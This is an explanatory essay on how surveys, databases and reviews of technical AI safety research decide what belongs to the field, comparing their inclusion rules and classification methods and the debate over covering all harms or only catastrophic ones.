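# What Counts as Technical AI Safety in Overviews of the Field

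## What is being decided when an overview says what counts as AI safety?

Technical AI safety is research on how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, test them for abilities such as planning a cyberattack, study the computations inside them (interpretability), and build tools to monitor them while they run. The word "technical" separates this from work on laws, treaties and company policy. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues with setting the early technical agenda, which concerned harmful behaviour arising from poor design.

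The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, points out that the field has no central journal and no single category in the large research repositories. Anyone describing the field must first decide what belongs to it, and people decide differently. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines the subject as technical work meant to stop future AI from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers large-scale misuse as well as accidents. By these definitions alone, a project that keeps a chatbot from helping someone grow a dangerous virus belongs in the second survey but not the first.

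### Kinds of field overview

A field overview is any survey, annual review, map, database or bibliometric study that claims to describe AI safety research as a whole. Arb Research's annual review, the third in its series, is a good example of an informal overview. It sorts about 800 links into a tree of research agendas to help newcomers find their way around. Its compilers spent roughly two hours on each entry.

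A systematic review is stricter because the reviewers record their search terms and their reasons for excluding papers, so that someone else could repeat the search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of scholarly papers in November 2023 and got 2,666 results. They added 117 papers by following citations outward from 11 influential ones, and after two rounds of reading they kept 383.

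Bibliometric counts are made without reading every article. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles as safety or not safety, then built a classifier to imitate their judgement across a very large collection. The results show how many safety articles there are, which countries and institutions they come from, and how often they are cited. A company survey covers only a few firms. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach.

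Expert consensus documents set out what researchers ought to work on, whereas the other kinds of overview mostly record what researchers have done. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, circulated drafts, and kept to points of broad agreement. They wrote it to complement the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them.

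### Topic boundaries

Every overview has an inclusion rule, the stated or unstated test that a work must pass to appear in it. A topic boundary is an inclusion rule about subject matter. For example, Casper and Mindermann exclude AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Most arguments over topic boundaries concern a handful of subjects, each with its own vocabulary.

Some of the arguments are about which harms matter. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from people losing control of an AI system or from terrorists using one to make a biological weapon. AI ethics research deals with harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. A typical example is a study of whether a credit-scoring model treats applicants of one race worse than those of another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini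 want the field to include both. On their Safety Conception, research is AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems.

Other arguments concern methods that make a model both safer and a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Robustness is how well a model keeps working on unusual, noisy or deliberately hostile inputs, such as an image of a road sign with a few pixels altered to fool an image classifier. Work on these two topics is a large part of what companies publish. Delaney and colleagues assigned 31 of their 80 papers to improving human feedback and 10 to robustness, so a reviewer who regarded both as ordinary product development would exclude just over half of the collection. The team sees no clear boundary between safety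 research and capabilities research, which is work on making AI more able.

Two more terms come from attempts to find such a boundary by measurement. Capabilities correlation is how closely models' ranking on a safety benchmark follows their ranking on general ability. If ten models rank in nearly the same order on a test of truthfulness as on a set of school examinations, the correlation is high, and the truthfulness test may be measuring little beyond general ability. Safetywashing is presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. A company would be safetywashing if it advertised a new model as safer based only on that truthfulness score.

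Agent foundations, at the theoretical end, is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, goals and decision-making. It is meant to help align very capable systems, which means making their goals and behaviour match what people intend. Someone in this area might try to define precisely what it means for a machine to have a goal. Technical AI governance, at the practical end, is technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as ways to check that a company is complying with a rule. Delaney and colleagues name technical AI governance as a separate kind of research and leave it out of their count. Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research but include hardware that would let a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets.

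### Source boundaries and the people who draw them

A source boundary includes or excludes work based on where or how it appeared. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh drew mainly on peer-reviewed papers. They acknowledge that this leaves out much of the grey literature, meaning preprints, reports, company posts and forum posts outside peer-reviewed venues. For example, their review does not cover a new result that a researcher posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety debate takes place. ETO ran its classifier on English-language articles only. Its *AI safety* page credits Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles for 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588, but the second figure excludes anything Tsinghua's researchers wrote in Chinese.

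The two sorts of boundary can be hard to tell apart by their effects. If a subfield publishes mostly on forums, a rule that admits only journal and conference papers leaves out most of that subfield's work, even if the reviewers had no view about its subject.

Two teams could adopt the same written rules and still produce different overviews, because they know different people and recognise different work. Arb Research's *Methodology* page is unusually open about this. The team collected every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, but its automatic search picked up preprints by anyone else only if the title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". The team also gathered links by hand and from other people's lists. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team then asked 50 technical safety researchers for quick comments. This is probably the sensible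 way to cover a great deal of material with few people, but it favours work by people whom the compilers already regard as safety researchers. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, written by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, acknowledges a likely bias towards the areas its author knows best.

### The rule people state and the rule they apply

Reading an overview's definition is therefore not enough to tell what it counts as AI safety in practice. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes between manifest and operative concepts. The manifest concept is the explicit, public one that people think they are applying, while the operative concept is the one that governs what they do.

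Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, explains the difference with a story about her son's school. The district defined pupils as "tardy" if they arrived after the 8:25 bell, and those who were tardy too often could be suspended. When the family was running late one Wednesday, her son told her not to worry, because on Wednesdays his teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. Anyone who arrived before then was marked present. The district's definition was the manifest concept, and the teacher's practice determined the operative one. Haslanger does not argue that either has to be the real meaning of the word. She treats it as a further question which definition, if any, would best serve a school's purposes in keeping such records.

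Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply her distinction to AI safety. They argue that many researchers would agree, if asked, that the field is about preventing harm from AI, yet in practice treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to it.

Overviews show the same sort of gap, on a smaller scale, between what they say they cover and what they list. Arb Research says that it ignores misuse and general tests of capability. Yet its list has headings for tests of whether models know things useful for biological and chemical weapons (six outputs), safeguards against malicious retraining of models that anyone can download (five), and "Capability evals" (34). There may be a good reason for each of these, but the list covers more than the stated rule allows. The compilers also say that they try to include early-stage work that is hard to write up, and that they mostly fail.

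Software can also cause an overview to miss papers. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their survey after faulty code excluded relevant papers from the first version. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, so an interpretability paper that used none of them there could be included only through the citation search.

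### Boundary-work

The sociology of science partly explains why people draw the line in one place rather than another. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noted that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, while school administrators, funding agencies and journal editors went on separating them every day. He proposed to study how scientists do it. He used the term "boundary-work" for attributing selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from a rival activity, usually before an audience that controls money or authority.

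Gieryn's first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London when paid research posts were scarce. Tyndall competed with the clergy and engineers for public esteem. Against the clergy, he described science as empirical and useful. Against engineers, whose machines many Britons believed owed nothing to scientific research, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science has all of these qualities and Tyndall emphasised the ones that distinguished it from the rival he was facing.

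The second case is closer to a dispute within a field. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character, as a science. The city's anatomists said that it was too vague to test and that Combe was pursuing a religious mission. The anatomists won. Combe did not get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science gave phrenology no section. Physiologists later took over some of phrenology's ideas without admitting the phrenologists to their field.

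Gieryn's last example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the government wanted to restrict scientific publication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from technology when it argued against the restrictions, but linked the two when it argued for research funding. Gieryn infers from his three cases that boundary-work can help scientists expand into a domain that others claim, keep authority and resources from rivals within their own field, and protect their autonomy.

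Gieryn expected to find the same practice at the borders between disciplines and specialties within science, and AI safety looks like a good candidate. Delaney and colleagues observe that a reputation for safe development helps a company attract staff and customers, which gives the company a reason to count RLHF as AI safety. A group asking governments to fund neglected safety research has a reason to exclude it. These incentives don't prove that a particular overview drew its boundary for such a reason, which would take evidence about that overview, or that the boundary is wrong. Gieryn studied speeches and reports aimed at the public and politicians, whereas a reading list for newcomers may omit a topic because nobody on the team had time for it.

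### What depends on the line

An overview that says what counts as AI safety is deciding, first, how large the field is. The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author listed the organisations, checked their staff pages, LinkedIn and output, and made what the post describes as an intuitive guess for each, counting teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Arb Research puts more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" on a single agenda it calls iterative alignment, in which the teams that finish training models at most large AI companies adjust the models' outputs. If few of those people are already among the 600, including them would nearly double the technical field.

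Estimates for past years change as well. A reader noticed that the author's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 in a 2022 version of the post to over 100 in the new one. The author explained that the new list included more organisations and that the new model assigned each organisation its current number of staff for every year since its founding.

Claims that AI safety is neglected also depend on what counts as safety. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported ETO's finding that under 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, and ETO titled its update with 2023 data *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO used a broad definition of safety, which Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted was in dispute; a definition limited to existential risk would have produced a smaller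 share from the same articles. A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. That share starts well below ETO's figure and ends well above it. Growth accounts for some of the difference, but the two counts also use different pools of papers and different tests of relevance, so they cannot be joined into one trend.

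Even a finding of no papers can depend on what the reviewers count as AI safety. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and suggested that the topic might progress slowly without outside funding. They note in a footnote that DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems in general. Reviewers with a looser definition might have counted some of those papers and found a smaller gap.

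Finally, where the line is drawn affects whom governments and funders listen to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the borders of a discipline help determine which researchers are treated as experts and get a place in public and political discussion. Casper and Mindermann wrote a section of their document to inform research funding, standards and international coordination, and the people who attended the Singapore meeting shaped the document's priorities. Three of the Singapore contributors, Alan Chan, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, also informally reviewed Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if policymakers consult only the people a narrow concept picks out, they may never hear about work that would have reduced harm, though they do not claim that a definition injures anyone directly.

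## How do overviews draw the line in practice?

ETO counts articles in a large database, so it needs a definition that several people, and eventually software, can apply consistently. Arb Research compiles a reading list, so its team can judge each item individually. Between them, they use most of the available methods: keywords, a trained classifier, a language model and the judgement of people who read the work.

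### ETO's definition

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with minimal adverse side effects. The reasoning is that a system's laboratory results may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays well in tests may fail on images from a different make of scanner, or on images designed to fool it. The definition does not refer to catastrophe or future AI.

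To count as "focused on" safety, an article must have safety as its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. The connection to safety must also be direct. ETO's guidance for annotators gives the example of an article arguing that utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best overall consequences, is the best moral theory and that AI developers should therefore adopt it. That article probably doesn't qualify, though one on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values probably does. An article on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, probably doesn't qualify either, even if the variant makes models more accurate and accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

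The definition also depends on what a system's makers intend, which they often leave unstated. ETO tells annotators to assume that makers do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Designers of self-driving cars presumably don't want them to kill people, and designers of credit-scoring algorithms presumably don't want to discriminate illegally by race. A credit-scoring model that discriminates has therefore failed at its intended function, so the definition covers fairness research even though it sounds like an engineering definition. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, which excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

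ETO then lists topics that ordinarily qualify. They include:

- robustness, explainability (making a system's decisions understandable) and unwanted bias;
- alignment with human values, and ways of specifying goals so that a system pursues the right one;
- monitoring, control, and testing in the setting where people will use the system;
- putting a specific definition of fairness or ethics into practice;
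- governance measures, user training and developer training that affect how a system performs or what side effects it has.

Arguments about what fairness ought to mean don't usually qualify, nor does most privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO also leaves out research that uses AI to solve another field's safety problems, such as detecting intruders on a computer network. It excludes studies of AI safety research, such as a paper presenting ETO's own counts, and research agendas, probably even the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues.

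Some governance measures qualify, but ETO considers public policy research less likely to, because it usually concerns incentives for other people to build safer systems rather than how to build them. Articles are also less likely to qualify if they rely on benchmark gains to make their case or if their main contribution is to reframe a problem. If annotators can't tell whether an article is relevant, they are supposed to leave it out.

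### From staff labels to a classifier

ETO's *Documentation* explains how ETO turned this definition into software. Staff gathered 2,806 articles, partly from AI research in general and partly from conferences, workshops and online collections with some connection to safety. They read each title and abstract and marked the article as safety or not safety. Other researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ETO's parent organisation at Georgetown, then labelled 256 of the articles independently. The two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time, even though both groups had the same written definition, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance.

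To get more training data without reading thousands more articles, ETO used weak supervision, writing 83 simple rules, called labelling functions, for guessing whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine of them look for keywords, patterns in the text or publication dates. For example, a function might label an article "safety" whenever its abstract contains the phrase "adversarial example". The other 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only functions with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles each function picked out were correct according to the staff labels.

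On average, an article triggered about five of these functions, and their outputs conflicted on roughly a tenth of articles. Software combined the outputs into one provisional label per article. ETO then trained a classifier on the provisional labels using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting items into two groups. The training articles came from the 2,806 that staff had read and another 15,000 that nobody had labelled. Finally, ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in its database.

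The team tested the classifier on articles it had set aside. Precision was 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles the classifier called safety were not safety according to staff. Recall, the share of real safety articles it found, was 79.8%. At these rates, in a collection with 1,000 real safety articles, the classifier would find 798, miss 202 and wrongly add about 294, for a total of 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because the two kinds of mistake mostly cancel, but they may not cancel within a single country or subtopic.

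The rates may not hold across the whole database, because ETO measured them on a sample that included articles from safety-related venues, and safety work is presumably much rarer in AI research as a whole. The labelling functions also use publication dates. If a recent date makes a "safety" label more likely, some of the measured growth could come from the functions themselves. ETO says its figures are estimates and that it made the definition broad on purpose, to cover many plausible views of the field.

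### Arb Research's scope statement and list

ETO selects articles by topic, whereas *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* selects work by purpose. The work must aim to prevent harm that is large, unintended and caused by future AI. Each of these three conditions excludes work that ETO would count, such as a repair to a hiring algorithm already in use. The review sorts the remaining work into capability restraint, instruction-following, value alignment, control and risk awareness. Control here means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.

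They follow this with a list of things they ignore:

- misuse, policy and strategy;
- intelligence-gathering from open sources;
- resilience and indirect risks;
- AI rights;
- general tests of capability;
- work close to "technical policy" or to products, such as standards, legislation, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity.

Arb Research describes the work it ignored as relevant, and says this work includes most research on capability restraint. ETO excludes topics because they fall outside its definition of AI safety research, whereas Arb Research simply did not cover these topics this time. Its *Methodology* page adds that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

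The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, such as a paper on human values by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman that had been available as a preprint since April 2024. The compilers moved agendas with no public output during the year to the end of the document, and put those they knew to be inactive in a section called "Graveyard".

Besides searching for preprints by keyword and by author, the team collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, and every post filed under AI on LessWrong. It added links from four people's regular round-ups, a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages. The review included about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in this raw collection, or roughly one in three. The team elsewhere mentions 3,300 candidate links, which would make the share closer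 to one in five. The two totals probably come from different stages of the work.

The team first had a language model filter out irrelevant links and assign the rest to research agendas, but found that it systematically left things out. They then used a deliberately cautious version of the filter, and people went through the remaining links by hand. A good paper that the cautious filter removed could only have entered the review another way, such as through a reviewer's suggestion.

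The team divided about 70 agendas among its members, who split and merged them as they worked. They defined an agenda fairly loosely, by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They say the 2025 agendas are less "charisma-based" than the previous year's, which suggests the earlier lists partly followed prominent people. They also tried having an AI system rebuild the categories from the papers, but were not impressed by the results.

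This way of working makes the review's size a poor measure of the field's growth. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers attribute the increase both to growth in the field and to searching harder. They think the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360, so by their estimate most of the increase in 2025 came from searching harder.

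### How each method errs

Keyword filters can't distinguish different meanings of a word. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of conference papers, gives the examples of "alignment", which can mean lining up two images, and "bias", which can be a purely statistical term. When Arb Research searched for "alignment", it got papers on sequence indexing and had to remove them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found most of their candidate papers through a keyword search, and kept only about one in seven of all the candidates.

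Keywords also miss papers that use different words for the same thing. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn that keyword searches take a lot of time to maintain and can go stale. For example, someone listing safety keywords in 2022 would have had no reason to include "inoculation prompting", one of the agendas in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not learn to behave badly in general. Grouping papers by which other papers they cite can catch work that doesn't use the expected terms, but Aiken and colleagues note that the resulting groups do not correspond neatly to topics.

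A trained classifier reproduces the judgements of the people who labelled its examples, including their inconsistent ones. ETO's classifier probably also has some of the weaknesses of keyword search, since most of its labelling functions match words or dates. A classifier can also go out of date if researchers take up new subjects after the labelling is finished. These mistakes are hard for outsiders to notice, because a national total doesn't show which articles were counted.

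Language models can consider context, and they need written instructions rather than thousands of labelled examples. Silva gave a model definitions of AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and general machine learning, and had it sort papers into these four classes based on their titles and abstracts. Silva told it to keep doubtful papers in the ethics or safety class, so that a second, more detailed pass could remove them. The first pass put 3,172 papers in the safety class, and the second confirmed 2,182.

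As a check, a different company's model labelled samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first pass. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's safety or ethics concern was more than a side note, but much of this agreement could be chance because most papers pass that test. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the two human authors reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. In 18 of the 30 disagreements about the first pass, the author thought the study's model had wrongly kept a paper. This procedure can't detect mistakes that both models made.

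The definition in the instructions matters more than the choice of model. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller also used a language model, but its definition of safety included robustness and explainability. Silva matched 1,882 papers that the earlier study had labelled as safety and found that the new first pass classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

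Language models can also make things up. After Arb Research published its review, a commenter whose group's work appeared in it reported that three entries linked to real work but gave nonexistent titles. The URL for a fourth item, a critique of the group's approach, was an obvious placeholder. The compilers had restricted language models to one simple task at a time and reviewed the output closely, but they evidently missed some errors.

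Expert readers can recognise a safety paper that uses none of the usual words and judge what its authors were trying to do. But they are less consistent than software, as the disagreements at CSET show, and they can read only so much. Arb Research's compilers say they are specialists in almost none of the areas they cover. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added their own keywords to the papers they kept and acknowledge that this introduced some bias. Delaney and colleagues changed some of their categorisations after checking them with a language model. It is also hard to say how much a hand-built list has missed, because producing a figure comparable to ETO's 79.8% recall would require an independent search for the missing work.

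### Six invented works under five rules

The differences are easier to see if all the rules are applied to the same works. None of these six exists:

1. A method for making a credit-scoring model's error rates equal across racial groups.
2. A method of adversarial training for image classifiers, which means training them on pictures that someone has altered to cause mistakes.
3. A variant of RLHF that makes a chatbot follow its users' intentions more closely.
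4. A post on the Alignment Forum about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.
5. A paper on aligning language models in a Chinese journal, with its title and abstract in Chinese only.
6. A device built into AI chips that lets an inspector check whether a company has kept to a legal limit on the size of its training runs.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept a paper in their review only if it was mainly about AI, gave the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offered something useful beyond one narrow application. Delaney and colleagues looked only for work relevant to large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Silva reserves the safety class for work on highly capable systems, and considers only papers from the main programmes of ten conferences.

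The table ignores dates because the overviews cover different periods. It assumes works 1, 2, 3 and 6 are English-language papers from a major machine learning conference, indexed in the usual databases. It also assumes every work has a first author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, because the company survey would otherwise exclude nearly all of them. "Topic" and "source" show which kind of boundary excludes a work, and "unclear" means the published rule does not determine whether the work is included.

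| Invented work | ETO | *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Delaney and colleagues | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit-scoring fairness method | In | Out (topic) | Unclear | Out (topic) | Out (topic) |
| 2. Adversarial training for image classifiers | In | Unclear | In | In | Out (topic) |
| 3. RLHF variant | In | In | In | In | In |
| 4. Forum post on corrigibility | Out (source) | In | Out (source) | Out (source) | Out (source) |
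| 5. Chinese-language alignment paper | Out (source) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Out (source) |
| 6. Chip-based compliance check | Unclear | Out (topic) | Unclear | Out (topic) | In |

Only the RLHF variant is in all five overviews, even though people often dispute whether such work is safety research. All five teams treat training a model to follow human intentions as a safety topic, and none of them excludes work because it also improves a product. ETO comes closest to doing so, since it would be less likely to include the paper if its main evidence were a better benchmark score.

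ETO counts the fairness method because of the assumption about what designers of credit-scoring systems intend. Silva would record it, but as ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search would find it only if the title, abstract or keywords contained a word such as "robust". They might then reject it for being specific to lending, or keep it because the method would also work on other classifiers.

Arb Research's rule is hard to apply to adversarial training because it depends on the purpose of the research. An image classifier is not the sort of system the compilers have in mind, but researchers might use one to study a weakness that they expect in much more capable systems. Silva's rule depends on the type of model, so robustness research on narrow image models counts as reliability, while the same research on a language model would count as safety.

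The overviews that exclude the forum post do so because of its format, not its subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a paper on corrigibility among their representative examples, and ETO's topics include the control of AI systems. ETO could count the post if its author rewrote it as a paper and put it on a preprint server. The three other overviews that exclude the post cover only papers, and Silva's covers only those from the ten conferences.

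Three of the verdicts on the Chinese-language paper are unclear because those teams state no rule about language. All three teams would probably miss it, since they searched with English terms or in places where English predominates. ETO might count the paper if it has an English abstract. ETO first identifies AI articles by running software on anything with an English title or abstract, but it describes its safety classifier as covering English-language articles.

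The chip-based check is the hardest to place. It is meant to make companies obey a rule, which resembles the incentive-shaping work that ETO is inclined to leave out, but ETO also accepts some governance measures. An annotator who followed the instruction to exclude doubtful cases would probably reject it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for governance recommendations as well as technical methods, but they required papers to be motivated by a need for safe algorithms, and a device that reports on a chip's use may not meet that condition. Arb Research and Delaney's team both set this kind of work aside as a separate subject. Of the five rules, only Silva's clearly includes it, because the safety class has a group of 28 papers on technical governance and policy.

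## Should any harm from AI be in scope, or only catastrophic harm?

The five rules classify the credit-scoring method differently mainly because they count different harms. A bank that unfairly refuses someone a loan does real harm, but not catastrophic harm. Philosophers, AI researchers and safety engineers have argued about whether one field should cover both kinds.

Many people who want a narrower field are thinking of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk also includes disasters that humanity would recover from, such as an engineered epidemic that killed ten million people.

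### The case for including every harm

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their inclusive conclusion on the papers they reviewed, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini base theirs on the purposes that a concept of AI safety should serve. Their Safety Conception still excludes a good deal of research on AI and ethics. It leaves out work on whether a government may legitimately use an AI system and on justice for people whom a system has already harmed. It may also leave out research on explaining a model's decisions to rejected loan applicants, if the explanations help them challenge those decisions without making the model any less harmful.

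*What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* argues that many researchers use one of two concepts of AI safety that are narrower than preventing any harm from AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. The evidence that researchers think this way consists mostly of definitions and mission statements. For example, the Alignment Forum says it exists above all because powerful misaligned AIs may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, emphasises long-term and extreme risks in its definition of ML safety. On the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is.

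The quotations show that the catastrophic concept is common, but they don't fit well with the claim that researchers profess a wide concept and act on a narrow one. Most come from people explaining what their field is for, and these people seem to profess the narrow concept. A wide field can also emphasize extreme risks. The evidence for the Engineering Conception is weaker. The main example, a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, recommends safety engineering as a way to bring safety and ethics researchers together.

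The main argument doesn't depend on who holds which concept, because it is about which concept would be best to have. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research that everyone already puts in the field, and that it should help to reduce harm from AI. Their argument from unity goes roughly like this:

1. Central AI safety research includes work on robustness, interpretability and human feedback. Researchers do this work on present systems, and it applies to harms of any size.
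2. It also includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which is not engineering.
3. A catastrophic boundary arbitrarily excludes much of the first group, and an engineering boundary excludes the second.
4. The aim of reducing harm from AI covers both groups, and a wider concept would add research with nothing to unite it.

They add that small and large harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

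The third premise is the weakest. Someone who cares only about catastrophe can still include an interpretability experiment on a present model if it is a step towards checking more powerful ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this relies on the extra assumption that lessons from present systems will carry over. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one whose authors already worry about catastrophe would state that assumption and be included. This is a fair objection to a rule based on how authors frame their work, but a weaker objection to one based on whether the results are likely to carry over.

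The argument from harm reduction rests on a comparison of three imagined research communities. The first ranks projects, and decides which experts policymakers should hear, by how much they can help reduce any harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. The two restricted communities will sometimes pass over a project that would have reduced more harm, so the unrestricted one should do best. The paper also raises the concern that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

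This conclusion follows almost directly from the description of the unrestricted community. If people already rank projects correctly by how much harm each would reduce, no restriction can improve their choices. But adopting a wide definition does not make anyone good at ranking projects. The argument also works only if other fields won't do the excluded work. Cancer researchers can ignore heart disease without making the world less healthy, because cardiologists study it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about whom policymakers consult, which suggests how exclusion could still cause a loss, but they do not measure how often this happens.

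A critic might fear that a wide field would neglect catastrophic risk. Proponents of a wide field answer that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it wouldn't. The main disagreement is probably about whether it deserves to come first, and no definition can settle that. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 100 deaths, and another would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million. The second project would save 1,000 lives in expectation, but only ten if it cut the chance by one in a hundred million. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so people who guess differently will disagree about which boundary does more good.

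### Krueger's history of "safety" and "alignment"

The case for a narrower field draws heavily on how the term "AI safety" has broadened. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the first half of a two-part newsletter post, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls that people worried about existential risk adopted the term around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The term then caught on with people who did not share the original worry. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director at the time, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger says that "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to fight this dilution.

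The meaning of "alignment" changed in a similar way. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the word originally referred to the hard technical problem of making an AI system share your goals closely enough that you could safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions because it had only learned to continue text. Alignment techniques turned such models into usable products, and researchers started using the word for getting language models to do what we want. Krueger objects that people now call a model "aligned" without saying how aligned it is or how they know. He also thinks that a perfectly aligned AI could still do great damage if the company it served cared only about profit.

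Krueger writes from his own recollections as a participant, and others start the history elsewhere. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering and treats existential risk as a late addition. Who seems to be broadening the term depends on where the history starts, so we can't use the history to decide which meaning is correct. It does show why people who introduced a term for a neglected problem might want to keep it narrow.

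### The case for a narrower field

The argument from neglectedness needs these premises:

1. Some catastrophes would be irreversible, and few people work on preventing them.
2. Companies have commercial reasons to fix many ordinary failures, and research on existing systems is easier to do and to judge.
3. If both kinds of work share a label, money and credit intended for preventing catastrophe will drift towards the easier and more profitable kind.

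The second half of premise 2 comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who use it against the Catastrophic Conception. Premise 3 is a plausible prediction about funders and researchers, but someone would have to check it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction. In a related 2020 forum post, Critch gave ten existing research areas scores out of 10 for how helpful they were to existential safety and how neglected they were. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Six of the areas are shown here, and the 2030 figures are his forecasts.

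| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

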